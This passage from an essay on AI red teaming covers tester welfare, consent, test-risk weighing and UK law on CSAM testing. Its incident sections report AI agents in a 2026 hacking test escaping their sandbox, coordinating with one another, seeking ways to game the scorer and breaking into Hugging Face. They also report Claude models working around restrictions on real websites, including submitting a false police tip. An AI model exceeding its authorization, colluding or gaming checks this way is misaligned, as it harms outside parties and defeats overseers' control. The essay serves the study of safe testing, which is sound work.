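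The evidence about lasting harm comes from research on soldiers. In several studies, US veterans who had killed people in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. Taking part in violence therefore seems to do more harm than witnessing it alone. But those soldiers killed real people, and the studies don't show how much of the effect would remain for a tester typing requests to a chatbot.

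The analogies make harm to testers plausible but don't show how common or severe it is. Pendse and colleagues go further, writing that red teamers are "currently experiencing traumatic distress" and citing the *AURA* study and press reports. Those sources support the claim for some red teamers but not for the profession as a whole.

Employers shouldn't wait for better data before acting, though. Pendse and colleagues argue from the ordinary workplace safety principle that employers should identify hazards and reduce them as far as possible, and they compare mental health support to a firefighter's protective gear. A factory owner wouldn't need to know exactly how many workers a machine injures before putting a guard on it. Warnings, breaks and a choice of topics cost little and seem justified on the present evidence, while the case for expensive programs depends more on whether they work.

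### Safeguards borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues looked for safeguards in four professions with similar demands. Actors, for example, sometimes play patients with depression or cancer so that medical trainees can practice, and some have developed similar symptoms in daily life. The table lists some of these professions' practices and the versions suggested for red teamers.

| Profession | Practice | Version for red teamers |
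|---|---|---|
| Actors | "De-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and debriefing with others | A separate username and chat app for attacks, then a group talk about how the session felt |
| Therapists | A varied caseload, to prevent emotional exhaustion | Rotation among different kinds of projects |
| Conflict photographers | Limiting exposure to traumatic images as if they were radiation | A personal list of warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly, that mean it is time to stop |
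| Content moderators | Smaller images, muted sound and talking to colleagues | Similar controls, plus paid peer supporters who have done content work |

Practitioners in these fields recommend the methods, but the paper contains little evidence from trials. The most useful result comes from research on moderators. Those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers made mental health services available, but using the services had no significant link with lower distress. Counseling may still help, because the most distressed people are the most likely to seek it. Talking to colleagues may help less than this result suggests, because people who feel well find it easier to talk.

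Workers themselves rate counseling more favorably. In the *AURA* survey, professional support scored 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, about the same as journaling and just behind disconnecting from work. Only five of the nine red teamers had used it, compared with 72% of the whole group. One red teamer who was interviewed didn't feel affected enough to join. Low use can mislead organizers. After the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON, the organizers took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it.

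Some of the moderators' methods would spoil a test. A tester can't mute a voice assistant while judging whether its tone is threatening, and turning pictures gray would hide the skin tones that a fairness tester has to count. Prepared prompts address moral injury directly. One tester in the *AURA* study liked working from a ready-made list because it was reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". But a tester who sends only prepared prompts is running something close to a benchmark and will find fewer surprises.

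Pendse and colleagues also suggest that employers describe the work as "bearing witness" to harms that AI could cause. This might help testers who already see it that way, but it doesn't reduce their exposure and costs the employer almost nothing. Their proposal that employers tell testers which safety features resulted from the testers' findings seems better, partly because a company that ignored the findings would have nothing to report.

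Nobody has properly tested any of these packages on red teams. Zhang and colleagues developed eight recommendations, including flexible well-being support and clearer career paths, and workers in the workshops generally approved of them. But no organization put them into practice as part of the study, so nobody knows whether they reduce distress.

### Informed consent and the right to refuse a topic

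Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about sensitive content before they started and let them choose their own topics. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. Many people who do similar work get less protection. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks for crowdworkers and found no shared standard for warnings. The designers relied on their own assumptions about what would upset people, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the work was over. The paper opens with a composite story in which a worker accepts a task about emotions in online chats and finds messages to a suicide hotline.

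Many designers believed that warnings would reduce data quality. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) found a related conflict in separate sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. Workers wanted specific warnings, while designers worried that details would put people off. But if a fuller description would make someone decline, they haven't really consented without it. Some warnings may increase anxiety, especially in people with past trauma, which is a better reason for restraint. A warning can name the subject without describing the worst example.

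Red teamers also cannot fully consent in advance, because nobody knows what the model will produce, so they need to be able to stop partway through without losing pay. Anthropic consulted professionals who recommended paying for time instead of output, and it paid reviewers at least $20 an hour. But it paid most of the attackers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so a break cost them money. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and they were probably the most at risk if the work did harm anyone.

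A right to refuse can also move the harm to someone else. One woman told Ren and colleagues that when men on her team objected to testing for pornographic output, managers gradually replaced them with women, until women did all of that work. Ren and colleagues add that managers saw women as less likely to quit. This is mostly one person's account, and only two of the 17 participants were women, but the same thing could happen anywhere. Suppose six testers each spend five hours a week on sexual violence. If four opt out and the company changes nothing else, the other two will each spend 15 hours on it. To avoid this, the company has to hire more people or test less, and if it tests less, it should disclose the gap in testing.

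Testing for fairness creates a harder conflict, because it gives employers a reason to recruit the people whom the work may hurt most. One interviewee in the *AURA* study warned against "a team full of white guys testing the feature", because people who have experienced an insult are more likely to recognize it. The same interviewee also said that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have a long-term effect. Employers should at least invite such testers instead of assigning them, and pay them for their expertise.

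Employees can have trouble using these rights even when they formally have them. A tester on a short contract may reasonably fear that refusing one topic will mean no further work. A list of topics that each tester agrees to at the start would help, since nobody would then have to refuse a manager in person.

### Confidentiality and contractors without health benefits

Testers often sign non-disclosure agreements, which companies want because a description of a working attack could help criminals. These agreements limit what testers can publish, and they make it hard for a tester to explain to a friend or a therapist why a session was upsetting, since that would mean describing what the model did. Such agreements have also kept content workers from speaking up about their working conditions.

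Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover emotions, so testers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work feels, but assuming this is risky. It would be safer for the agreements to explicitly allow testers to tell any licensed clinician whatever is relevant and to talk freely with colleagues on the same project. This would add little risk for the company, since clinicians already have duties of confidentiality.

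People who are allowed to talk may still choose not to. Some moderators feared that a company counselor would report them to their employer, and others didn't want to traumatize the counselor. One worker in the *AURA* study compared seeking comfort at home to exposing loved ones to "second-hand smoke". These concerns are a good argument for counselors from outside the company and for support from people who have seen similar material.

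Contractors may have no counselor. All respondents to the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but nearly all were full-time employees or full-time contractors, and one interviewee said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Crowdworkers usually work alone and have no human resources department to complain to. Pendse and colleagues cite a content moderator without adequate insurance who had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to see a psychiatrist.

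One proposal is a professional organization modeled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid reviewers, a tester would need to work 1,377 hours to earn that much. Someone working 15 hours a week would earn only $15,600 a year, but could qualify by days worked if they spread those hours over three days a week. A specialist who tests for a few hours a year would not qualify either way.

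For short contracts, it would be more practical for the company to pay for a set number of counseling sessions, available for some months after the work ends. Interviewees in the *AURA* study described effects that lasted long after exposure, so support that stops with the contract may end too early. The company that orders the test should pay even when a vendor employs the testers, because otherwise it could avoid the cost by outsourcing.

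### Can companies automate the work away?

A company could try to expose fewer people to harmful material. Microsoft's white paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes PyRIT, a tool that can write prompts, carry out attacks and score the responses. Some content workers in the *AURA* study welcomed automation that would reduce their exposure and weren't worried about losing their jobs to it.

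Gillespie and colleagues reply that automation may make the remaining human work even less visible and divert money from the people who still do it. They base this on the history of other online labor, not on a documented case in red teaming. Automation still requires people to label harmful examples to train the classifier, which one tester in China compared to a chicken-and-egg problem. People also have to check the results, and Pendse and colleagues expect the cases left for humans to be more disturbing than those testers see now.

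Automation could increase testers' exposure to harmful outputs. Suppose a team writes 1,000 attacks a week and sees 100 harmful outputs. The company then buys a tool that runs 100,000 attacks a week and flags 5,000 outputs as harmful. The team checks 1,000 of those and finds that 800 are harmful, eight times as many as before, though it reads the same number of outputs in total. The testers no longer have to think like abusers, so their risk of moral injury probably falls, but their risk of secondary trauma rises. The company could avoid the extra exposure by checking a smaller sample or by letting testers read a description before opening a picture.

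Full automation would remove the problem, but researchers doubt that it is possible. Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that only a person can judge all the ways people might use an AI system. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that tools should complement human judgment, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate. Those complaints concern tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. The argument about judgment should last longer, because even with better tools, someone still has to decide which outputs count as harmful.

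Gillespie and colleagues base their case on the fact that people are doing this work now and need support, whether or not machines could replace them later. Their argument is compatible with automation, since a company can buy the tool and still keep the counselors. To show that it had done so, the company could publish how many people still read harmful outputs, how many hours a week they spend doing it, and whether contractors get the same support as employees.

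## When a test can itself cause harm

A test can harm outsiders as well as testers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models broke into another company. Tests can harm outsiders in several ways, and a precaution against one kind of harm may be useless against another.

Some outputs are harmful as soon as they exist. A fake nude of a singer wrongs the singer even if the tester deletes it an hour later, and making sexual imagery of children is a crime in many countries.

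Other outputs are harmful only if they leak. Instructions for making a weapon do no harm while they are stored on an encrypted disk that only two people can open. A thief or a careless employee could pass them to someone who would use them, so secure storage removes much of the risk.

Finally, the tested system may act on the outside world. An AI agent can send emails, run code and fill in forms, so the damage may happen on a stranger's computer before any tester has read the output. Storing the output safely doesn't prevent this, so the tester has to control what the agent can reach.

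### Weighing a test against a safer one

In all of these cases, a test is justified if the additional harm it is expected to prevent, compared with the best safer test, exceeds the harm it risks. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of preventing $50 million in damage counts as preventing $5 million.

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that manages business accounts, and there is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that would cost customers $50 million. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the flaw exists, testing the agent on the live internet with its safeguards off would reveal it 90% of the time. Testing on isolated copies of websites would reveal it 70% of the time and put no outsiders at risk.

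The live test would avert an expected $4.5 million in harm and the test on isolated copies $3.5 million, so the live test would avert $1 million more. If the agent has a 2% chance of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders during the live test, the expected damage is $400,000, and the live test is justified. If the chance is 6%, the expected damage is $1.2 million, and the company should use the isolated test. A company that overlooked the isolated test would compare $1.2 million with $4.5 million and wrongly go ahead with the live test.

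Usually nobody knows whether the chance is 2% or 6%, but the calculation still helps because it gives a break-even point, which here is 5%. The company can then ask whether it has good reason to think the real chance is lower. If its only reason is that nothing has gone wrong so far, it should probably choose the isolated test.

The rule also counts only harm that the company prevents. If the company fixes half of the flaws it finds, the live test's extra benefit falls to $500,000 and the break-even chance to 2.5%. This matters in practice because none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a company to hold back a release.

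A deeper problem is that the rule adds together harms to different people. The agent's customers get most of the benefit of the live test, while strangers who never agreed to it bear the risk. Medical researchers can't experiment on a patient without consent just because other patients would gain more than that patient loses, and a similar limit seems right here. Passing the rule should therefore be a minimum requirement. A company could also cap the risk to outsiders, however large the benefit, and promise to compensate anyone it harms. Where making the output is a crime, the test is illegal even if it passes the rule.

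### What thoroughness costs

A test can find a common flaw quickly, but ruling out a rare one takes a very large number of attempts. This follows from the rule of three, the 3/*n* limit used earlier for the fake-nude filter. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failure, the chance that *n* independent attempts are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

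Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts. The table shows how the cost grows, assuming each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $20 million accident, or an expected cost of $20 per attempt. The third column assumes a million similar requests per month after release.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that limit | Expected accident cost of the test |
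|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $600,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $6,000,000 |

Going from 300 attempts to 3,000 rules out another 9,000 failures a month for $54,000, or $6 each. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 rules out another 90 for $5.4 million, or $60,000 each. That last step would be far too expensive if the failure were an insulting joke, but it might be worth the money if the failure could kill people. Even then, the extra attempts would have to be safer than any other way of getting the same assurance.

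More thorough tests produce more harmful output. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 30,000 will produce about three failures. If it fails 1% of the time and nobody stops the run, there will be 300. A single failure also raises the number of attempts needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, from 30,000 to about 47,000.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester learns little more from thirty thousand slight rewordings of one request than from the first few.

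### Substitutes for weapons tests

The most direct test of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon would be to get full instructions from it and have someone follow them. No responsible tester would do that, so such tests all use a substitute for at least part of the process.

A proxy test measures something lawful or harmless in place of the dangerous output. For example, testers can ask a model about the background knowledge that specialists in a field need, or have it plan a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skills. A model that does badly on an easier task probably can't manage a harder one. But a good score is ambiguous, since a model that knows the textbook answer may not be able to help a beginner whose experiment keeps failing. A harmless question also doesn't test the safeguards, because the model has no reason to refuse it.

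Proxies are also hard to validate. In the hypothetical example above, the isolated test revealed the flaw 70% of the time, but with weapons nobody can measure that rate without running the dangerous test. Testers can compare a similar proxy with real performance in a harmless field, then hope that the relationship carries over.

Expert graders read a model's answer and judge whether it would work and how much it adds to what is already public, so nobody has to try it. They may overestimate an answer if they miss errors that would show up only in practice, or fill in a gap without noticing that a beginner would be stuck there. They may also underestimate it by dismissing as obvious the one hint that a beginner needed. Using more graders makes the judgment more reliable, but it also makes a leak more likely because more people have read the material.

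Restricted storage limits who can see the results and for how long. Anthropic removed text from the public version of one of its risk reports because it expected the text to increase the risk of misuse. It made that text available to an internal team and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic also cut some commercially sensitive text, which is a good reason to have outsiders check. But secrecy prevents other researchers from repeating the test, and a rival whose model has the same flaw may never hear about it.

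Testers can also stop once they have shown a flaw. If a model starts to answer a request that it should refuse, the tester can end the conversation before it reaches anything useful to a criminal. This proves that a safeguard failed, but not whether the rest of the answer would have been correct. It also gives only a rough estimate of how often the safeguard fails. If the first failure comes on the hundredth attempt, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 27. Engineers may not need a better estimate before they start a repair, but they need to test again afterwards because the first flaw may have hidden a second.

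Another option is to apply safeguards as if the model were dangerous, before establishing what it can do. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse before determining whether the model's abilities required them. Such a precaution may block some harmless questions, but it makes the riskiest tests of ability less urgent. Someone still has to test the safeguards, but this can be safer than testing the model's abilities, because a tester can check whether a filter blocks a request without seeing the answer.

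### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hacking tests use proxies too. In ExploitGym, an AI agent is given practice software with a known weakness and has to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test has no real victim as long as the agent stays inside its sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI said in an August technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had permission to attack the practice software, but nobody had authorized them to use the internet, work with one another or access Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

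OpenAI let two outside groups, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

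Many of those agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR found that agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. The agents kept looking for another way to cheat because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer, a check OpenAI apparently hadn't built.

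The agents' attempts also can't be treated as independent trials, because the agents cooperate. When a thousand agents share their discoveries, one agent's success can let all the others succeed. A long record of separate agents running without incident would have provided little evidence of what they could do together.

Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also misused a user's account at another company, which OpenAI didn't name, and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

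OpenAI had warnings before the new escape. In May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked that service out. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7, and the escape began the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

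OpenAI had a real reason to turn the safeguards off, because a test with them on would have measured how the product behaves rather than what the model can do. But that test would have been much safer. OpenAI later found that its usual instructions and software for customers could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test.

The best safer test, though, was the same test with better containment. OpenAI could have removed the tasks that no model had ever solved, watched the agents as they worked, and stopped after the June alarm. None of these changes would have greatly reduced what OpenAI learned about hacking ability. The July run was therefore unjustified under the weighing rule, even though the ability was well worth measuring. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. But after June 27, OpenAI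 had good evidence that an escape was more likely than it had assumed.

OpenAI says it has since blocked ExploitGym and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the experimental model. It says it is also cutting research systems off from most of the internet, putting high-risk code behind two separate layers of network isolation, and building a way to shut down a test quickly. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models during the overhaul.

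METR can't confirm that these changes work, because OpenAI's plans were outside its assignment. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable", so its numbers are estimates. They come from more than a thousand transcripts with the reasoning intact, which is much better evidence than outsiders usually get.

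California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

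The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. It says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count them very differently. The state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands could cost OpenAI far more.

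Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI calls it the first known unauthorized attack by a group of AI agents and attributes it to a rare combination of events. Both could be right. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but the June alarm made some kind of escape easy to foresee. California's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, part of a coalition of states that wrote to OpenAI earlier, similarly faulted it for having "so badly managed a security test".

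### Anthropic's tests on real websites

OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, whereas Anthropic's models reached the internet during hacking tests because someone had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four such cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online, with the safeguards of the released products turned off, and it attacked real systems. One model targeted a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

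The models had permission to attack the targets in the simulation, and under their instructions, the real targets counted as part of it. The fault was therefore almost entirely in the setup, and a better-behaved model might have done the same. A tester could have easily caught the error by trying to load an ordinary website from inside the sandbox before starting.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. This happened during tests and while employees were using Claude for work. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, which its permission to use the internet did not cover.

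Anthropic called the impact minimal, which may be fair for most of the websites, but even small harms can affect sensitive services. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic found and reported it "unacceptable".

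Anthropic then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company is improving its monitoring and plans to report on its models' behavior more often. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

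The suspension protects website owners, but it also makes the tests less informative. An agent on a copy of a website can't disturb a real police department, but it may behave differently if it can tell that the site is a copy. The models that worked around restrictions on real sites did so under conditions much like those that customers' agents face every day. Testing on copies may therefore miss some of the behavior that led Anthropic to adopt it. For now the suspension seems right, because Anthropic can improve its copies, while the owners of the real websites had no choice about being involved. Later, Anthropic could run a few live tests on sites whose owners have agreed to them, which would recover much of the lost information.

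### Whether the EU's research exemption covers these tests

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts some research. The summer's incidents have turned the boundary between regulated development and exempt research into a practical dispute. *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported in April 2025 that companies and lawyers were struggling with, among other questions, how the Act applies during development and how far its research exemption extends.

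The text of the Act gives the companies a strong argument. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Both incidents happened during testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

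The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but this exception probably doesn't defeat the argument. The Act uses that phrase for trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident doesn't fit that description well, even though the company it attacks is real. Anthropic's deliberate use of live websites in its evaluations comes closer.

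The opposing argument starts from the duty to assess risks. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to consider risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption removed everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar argument from a Bloomberg report, in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

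The case against OpenAI may also be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, than for the other model. OpenAI was selling a version of GPT-5.6 Sol by August. If that model was already on the European market in July, the test is hard to describe as pre-release research. OpenAI could answer that the tested version had fewer safeguards and was never for sale.

The companies could also base a defense on timing. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could investigate and fine developers only from August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The break-in at Hugging Face happened three weeks before that date. This defense may not help much because the duties already existed, but a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales would probably raise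 it.

The Commission has not yet taken a formal position. Its AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU. As of December 6, it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

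If the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could run its most dangerous tests with no duty under the Act to contain them, and could avoid the Act for longer by delaying release. A very narrow exemption could burden people who pose much less risk. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers whose work falls outside the exceptions would have to follow the same rules as companies such as Google, even if they work outside the EU. A university group might drop a useful test rather than follow those rules.

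A workable compromise would keep the content of a test exempt but apply the risk duties to its containment, at least for developers that already sell highly capable models in the EU. Regulators would have no say over whether OpenAI measures hacking ability, but they could ask what it did after the alarm on June 27. The AI Act's wording gives this reading some support but doesn't clearly require it, so a court may have to decide. Even research that is completely exempt from the Act must follow other EU law, and a company whose servers an agent has broken into can still use any remedies that law provides.

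## Testing for child sexual abuse imagery, where the output is a crime

To test whether an image generator will make fake nudes of adults, a tester can use photographs of adults who have consented. Children can't consent, so there is no similar way to test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes AI-generated imagery. Making or possessing CSAM is a crime in the UK and many other countries, with very few exceptions for people who have a good reason. A tester who asks a model for CSAM to check that it refuses may therefore have committed a serious offense if it complies.

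The usual safeguards for red teaming are therefore not enough for CSAM. A company can promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. Secure storage makes a weapons test much safer, but possessing CSAM is illegal even on an encrypted disk. A tester could go to prison even if the test would clearly prevent more harm than it risked.

### How the law restricts testing

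Red team members normally save a harmful output as evidence, show it to a second person to judge, and send it to the engineers who will repair the safeguard. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), each of these steps can be a separate offense, because English law punishes making, showing and possessing such an image. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the law covers images that show real children, use their likenesses or are entirely synthetic.

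AISI describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts", which slightly overstates the law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 excuses someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent or investigate crime. A company could argue that its safety test prevents crime, but only in court, after creating the image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) is more careful, saying that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". Either way, a sensible company lawyer would advise against testing this directly. AISI reports that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

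The same laws obstruct other safety work. A developer that wants to remove CSAM from its training data can't collect and review suspicious images. It can compare files with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images already known to the authorities, but this misses new images. Preventing people from fine-tuning a model to make CSAM is harder still, because the direct way to test a safeguard would be to fine-tune the model on CSAM, which the developer can't lawfully hold.

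Researchers also can't publish test outputs for others to check. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, found no open benchmark for evaluating a model's child safety and few tools for monitoring models for these harms. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's results, whereas in most areas of AI safety they can rerun the test.

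### The UK's testing defense

The UK Parliament has tried to solve this problem in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain crimes. The testers must be checking whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it.

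Both sections came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only give the minister this power. The government doesn't appear to have made any regulations yet. Until it does, a company that generates an illegal image during a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

The original bill covered testing only for CSAM. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government was extending the power to advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Section 112 lists the offenses for which regulations can provide a defense. In England and Wales, they include:

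- making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children
- making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted to create such images
- possessing a guide to sexually abusing children
- possessing extreme pornography
- creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent
- publishing obscene material

Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. Because possessing a guide is an offense, a tester who checks whether a chatbot will write such advice could end up with an illegal document.

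The list includes the offense concerning CSAM image generators, though that offense had not come into force by August 2026. It omits another new offense, making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images of people, which is already in force. A tester who retrains an ordinary model to see how easily it becomes such a tool might need a different defense. The Act provides one for people who take all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without consent. The minister can also add offenses to the list.

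### Who could test, and under what conditions

The Act doesn't restrict who can become an authorized tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and works to remove it. The government's memorandum adds that the minister could authorize officials in the Home Office or another department. AISI expects only "a small number" of organizations to qualify. The Act doesn't exclude universities, but a hobbyist who tests models without being asked has little chance of being authorized.

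The regulations can set conditions, let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorization, and impose fees to recover the government's costs. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but won't vote on individual authorizations. The memorandum calls choosing a tester "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That seems reasonable for deciding which laboratory may test a model, but the minister can also set conditions outside the regulations. Some of the most important rules, such as how long a tester may keep an image, could therefore get much less scrutiny than the regulations.

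The regulations may create new crimes for testers who break the conditions, but the maximum penalty is a fine. By comparison, someone who adapts an image generator to make CSAM will face up to five years in prison once that offense takes effect. The memorandum says the government is aware that a small number of authorized testers might seriously breach safety conditions, and that a criminal penalty may be needed for them.

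Neither the Act nor the memorandum settles whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defense. An employee who took images home for private reasons would presumably lose it, since that isn't testing. The answer is less clear for a laboratory that stored them carelessly. If the laboratory keeps its defense, its worst penalty might be a fine. But if every minor breach removes the defense, an honest tester could be charged with making CSAM because of a mistake in a logbook, and few organizations would volunteer to test. The regulations should remove the defense only for serious or deliberate breaches.

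The government has promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design support for testers' well-being and safeguards against leaks. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, also promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). These promises are sensible, but nobody can judge the system until its conditions exist.

### Voluntary testing and the AISI protocol

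The UK law allows testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Some members of the House of Lords also wanted to go further. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers would have made providers of online services, including chatbots, assess the risk that people could use their services to create CSAM. Providers regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within two working days. The amendment would have added this duty to the rules on image generators, but in the final Act those rules don't include it.

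A duty to assess the risk would still have let companies choose lawful substitutes for a direct test. It may be right to legalize direct testing before requiring it, because a government can't fairly require an illegal test. Once authorized testing exists, the case for requiring it of the most widely used image generators will be much stronger, since a company with a weak safeguard has the least reason to volunteer.

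AISI has also published a safety protocol with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. The protocol gives developers principles for designing models that are harder to misuse, and suggests ways for platforms that host other people's models to monitor use, limit access and respond to problems. It also identifies unsolved technical problems, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data and model outputs.

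The protocol is voluntary and gives testers no legal protection. It is meant to guide what companies do with test results and how they manage risks that testing doesn't cover. AISI acknowledges that tests before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders can run on their own computers. A model may pass every test before release and become dangerous after someone retrains it.

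### The proposed safe harbor in the United States

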